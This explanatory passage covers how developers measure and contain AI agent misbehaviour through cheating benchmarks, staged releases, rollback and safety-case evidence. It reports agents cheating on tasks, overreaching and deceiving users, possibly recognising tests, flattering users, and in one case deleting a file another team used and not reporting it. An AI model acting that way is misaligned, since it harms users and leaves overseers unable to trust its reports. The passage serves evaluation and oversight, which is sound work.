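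METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. Developers can get ideas for new tests from a catalogue like this, but they can't calculate a failure rate from it, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without an incident or how many incidents went unnoticed.

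### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Measuring how often a model cheats requires a fixed set of tasks. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the model cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

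*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates ranging from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences near the top of the ranking mean little. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance, and it is good evidence that training capable agents does not inevitably lead to reward hacking. Newer models often did better than older ones from the same company. For example, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. The scores do not show which change in training made the difference, or whether the newer models were better at recognising a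 test.

A low rate of cheating also does not guarantee good behaviour in other areas. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to malicious instructions hidden in text. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for its public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which is a possible conflict of interest. The company has a written policy on such conflicts and publishes its data for each model and environment.

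### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a small share of users and widens access if nothing goes wrong. The size and length of each stage determine which failures she can expect to see. To have a 95% chance of detecting at least one failure, she needs about

n = 3/(ps)

conversations, where p is the failure rate and s is the share of failures that her monitor catches. With p at 1 in 100,000 and s at 0.78, n is about 385,000. If the service handles a million conversations a day and 1% of them go to the new model, this takes about 38 days. With 10%, it takes less than four.

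A developer should run the old and new models side by side during each stage. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this variation. A developer who compares the new model's results this month with the old model's results last month could therefore credit or blame the new model for a difference that has another cause. Early users may also differ from later ones, so a first stage without problems is weaker evidence about how the model will behave in the last stage.

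If a stage of the release goes badly, the developer can roll back to an earlier version. She needs the old parameters and the system prompt, serving software and harness that went with them, and she has to decide what to do with memories that the new model saved. Rollback is faster than retraining and doesn't require understanding the fault. It can't undo what an agent has already done, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Once other people have copies of an open-weight model, its developer can't roll them back. For an agent, it may be quicker to remove its permissions first and replace the model afterwards.

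### Models that keep learning

Most language models have fixed parameters between releases. If a model learns continuously from its users, its test results soon go out of date. A developer who updates a model daily would need 3,000 new trials without a failure each day to keep the limit of 1 in 1,000, unless she could show that the updates were too small to matter.

Small changes can also add up unnoticed if a developer compares each version only with the one before it. If each update raises the rate of flattery by half a percentage point and her test detects only changes of two points or more, she will approve every update, and after 20 updates the rate will have risen by ten points. She can detect the rise by also comparing each version with a fixed reference version.

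Learning from users also creates a feedback loop. Their reactions replace the grader, so by the earlier arithmetic for reinforcement learning, any trait that earns slightly more approval will tend to spread. GPT-4o's flattery came partly from training on such reactions, but OpenAI had released the result as a separate version and could return to the previous one. A developer can keep the ability to go back by collecting data from users, training a candidate model on it separately, and replaying recent conversations with the candidate before release. The model then learns more slowly, but the developer tests every version before the public uses it.

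### The evidence that safety engineers ask for

In fields such as aviation and medical devices, a developer usually has to argue from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Researchers connected with the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme have adapted this approach to machine learning. In *Sufficiency of the learning process*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson divide the learning stage into selecting a type of model, training it, choosing settings such as the learning rate, and reusing existing models. They ask for evidence that the trained model performs well in the system where it will run, handles inputs unlike its training data, can be reused in other systems, and produces material that helps people analyse its outputs. The developer must also write a performance deficit report for the people who manage the data, describing what the model still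 does badly.

The guidance suits a system with a limited job. Engineers can list conditions to test for a self-driving car, such as flooded roads and failed sensors, but nobody can write a comparable list for a general assistant. The guidance also assumes that the developer has already defined the safety requirements, which is especially difficult for traits such as honesty. Reuse is also a problem, because almost every product built on a language model uses one that somebody else trained, and evidence from one product may not apply to another.

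The report on deficits is the easiest part to adopt. OpenAI's replay forecasts come close to such a report because they state a rate for each kind of misbehaviour before release, which the company can check afterwards. A developer who claimed that her model flattered users in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations would need to define flattery and measure how often her grader misses it. If the grader misses a fifth of cases, finding no flattery in 3,000 conversations supports an upper limit of only about 1 in 800, so she would need 3,750 conversations with none detected to support her claim. She would also have to show that those conversations resembled current use, and repeat the measurement whenever the model, its system prompt or its users changed.
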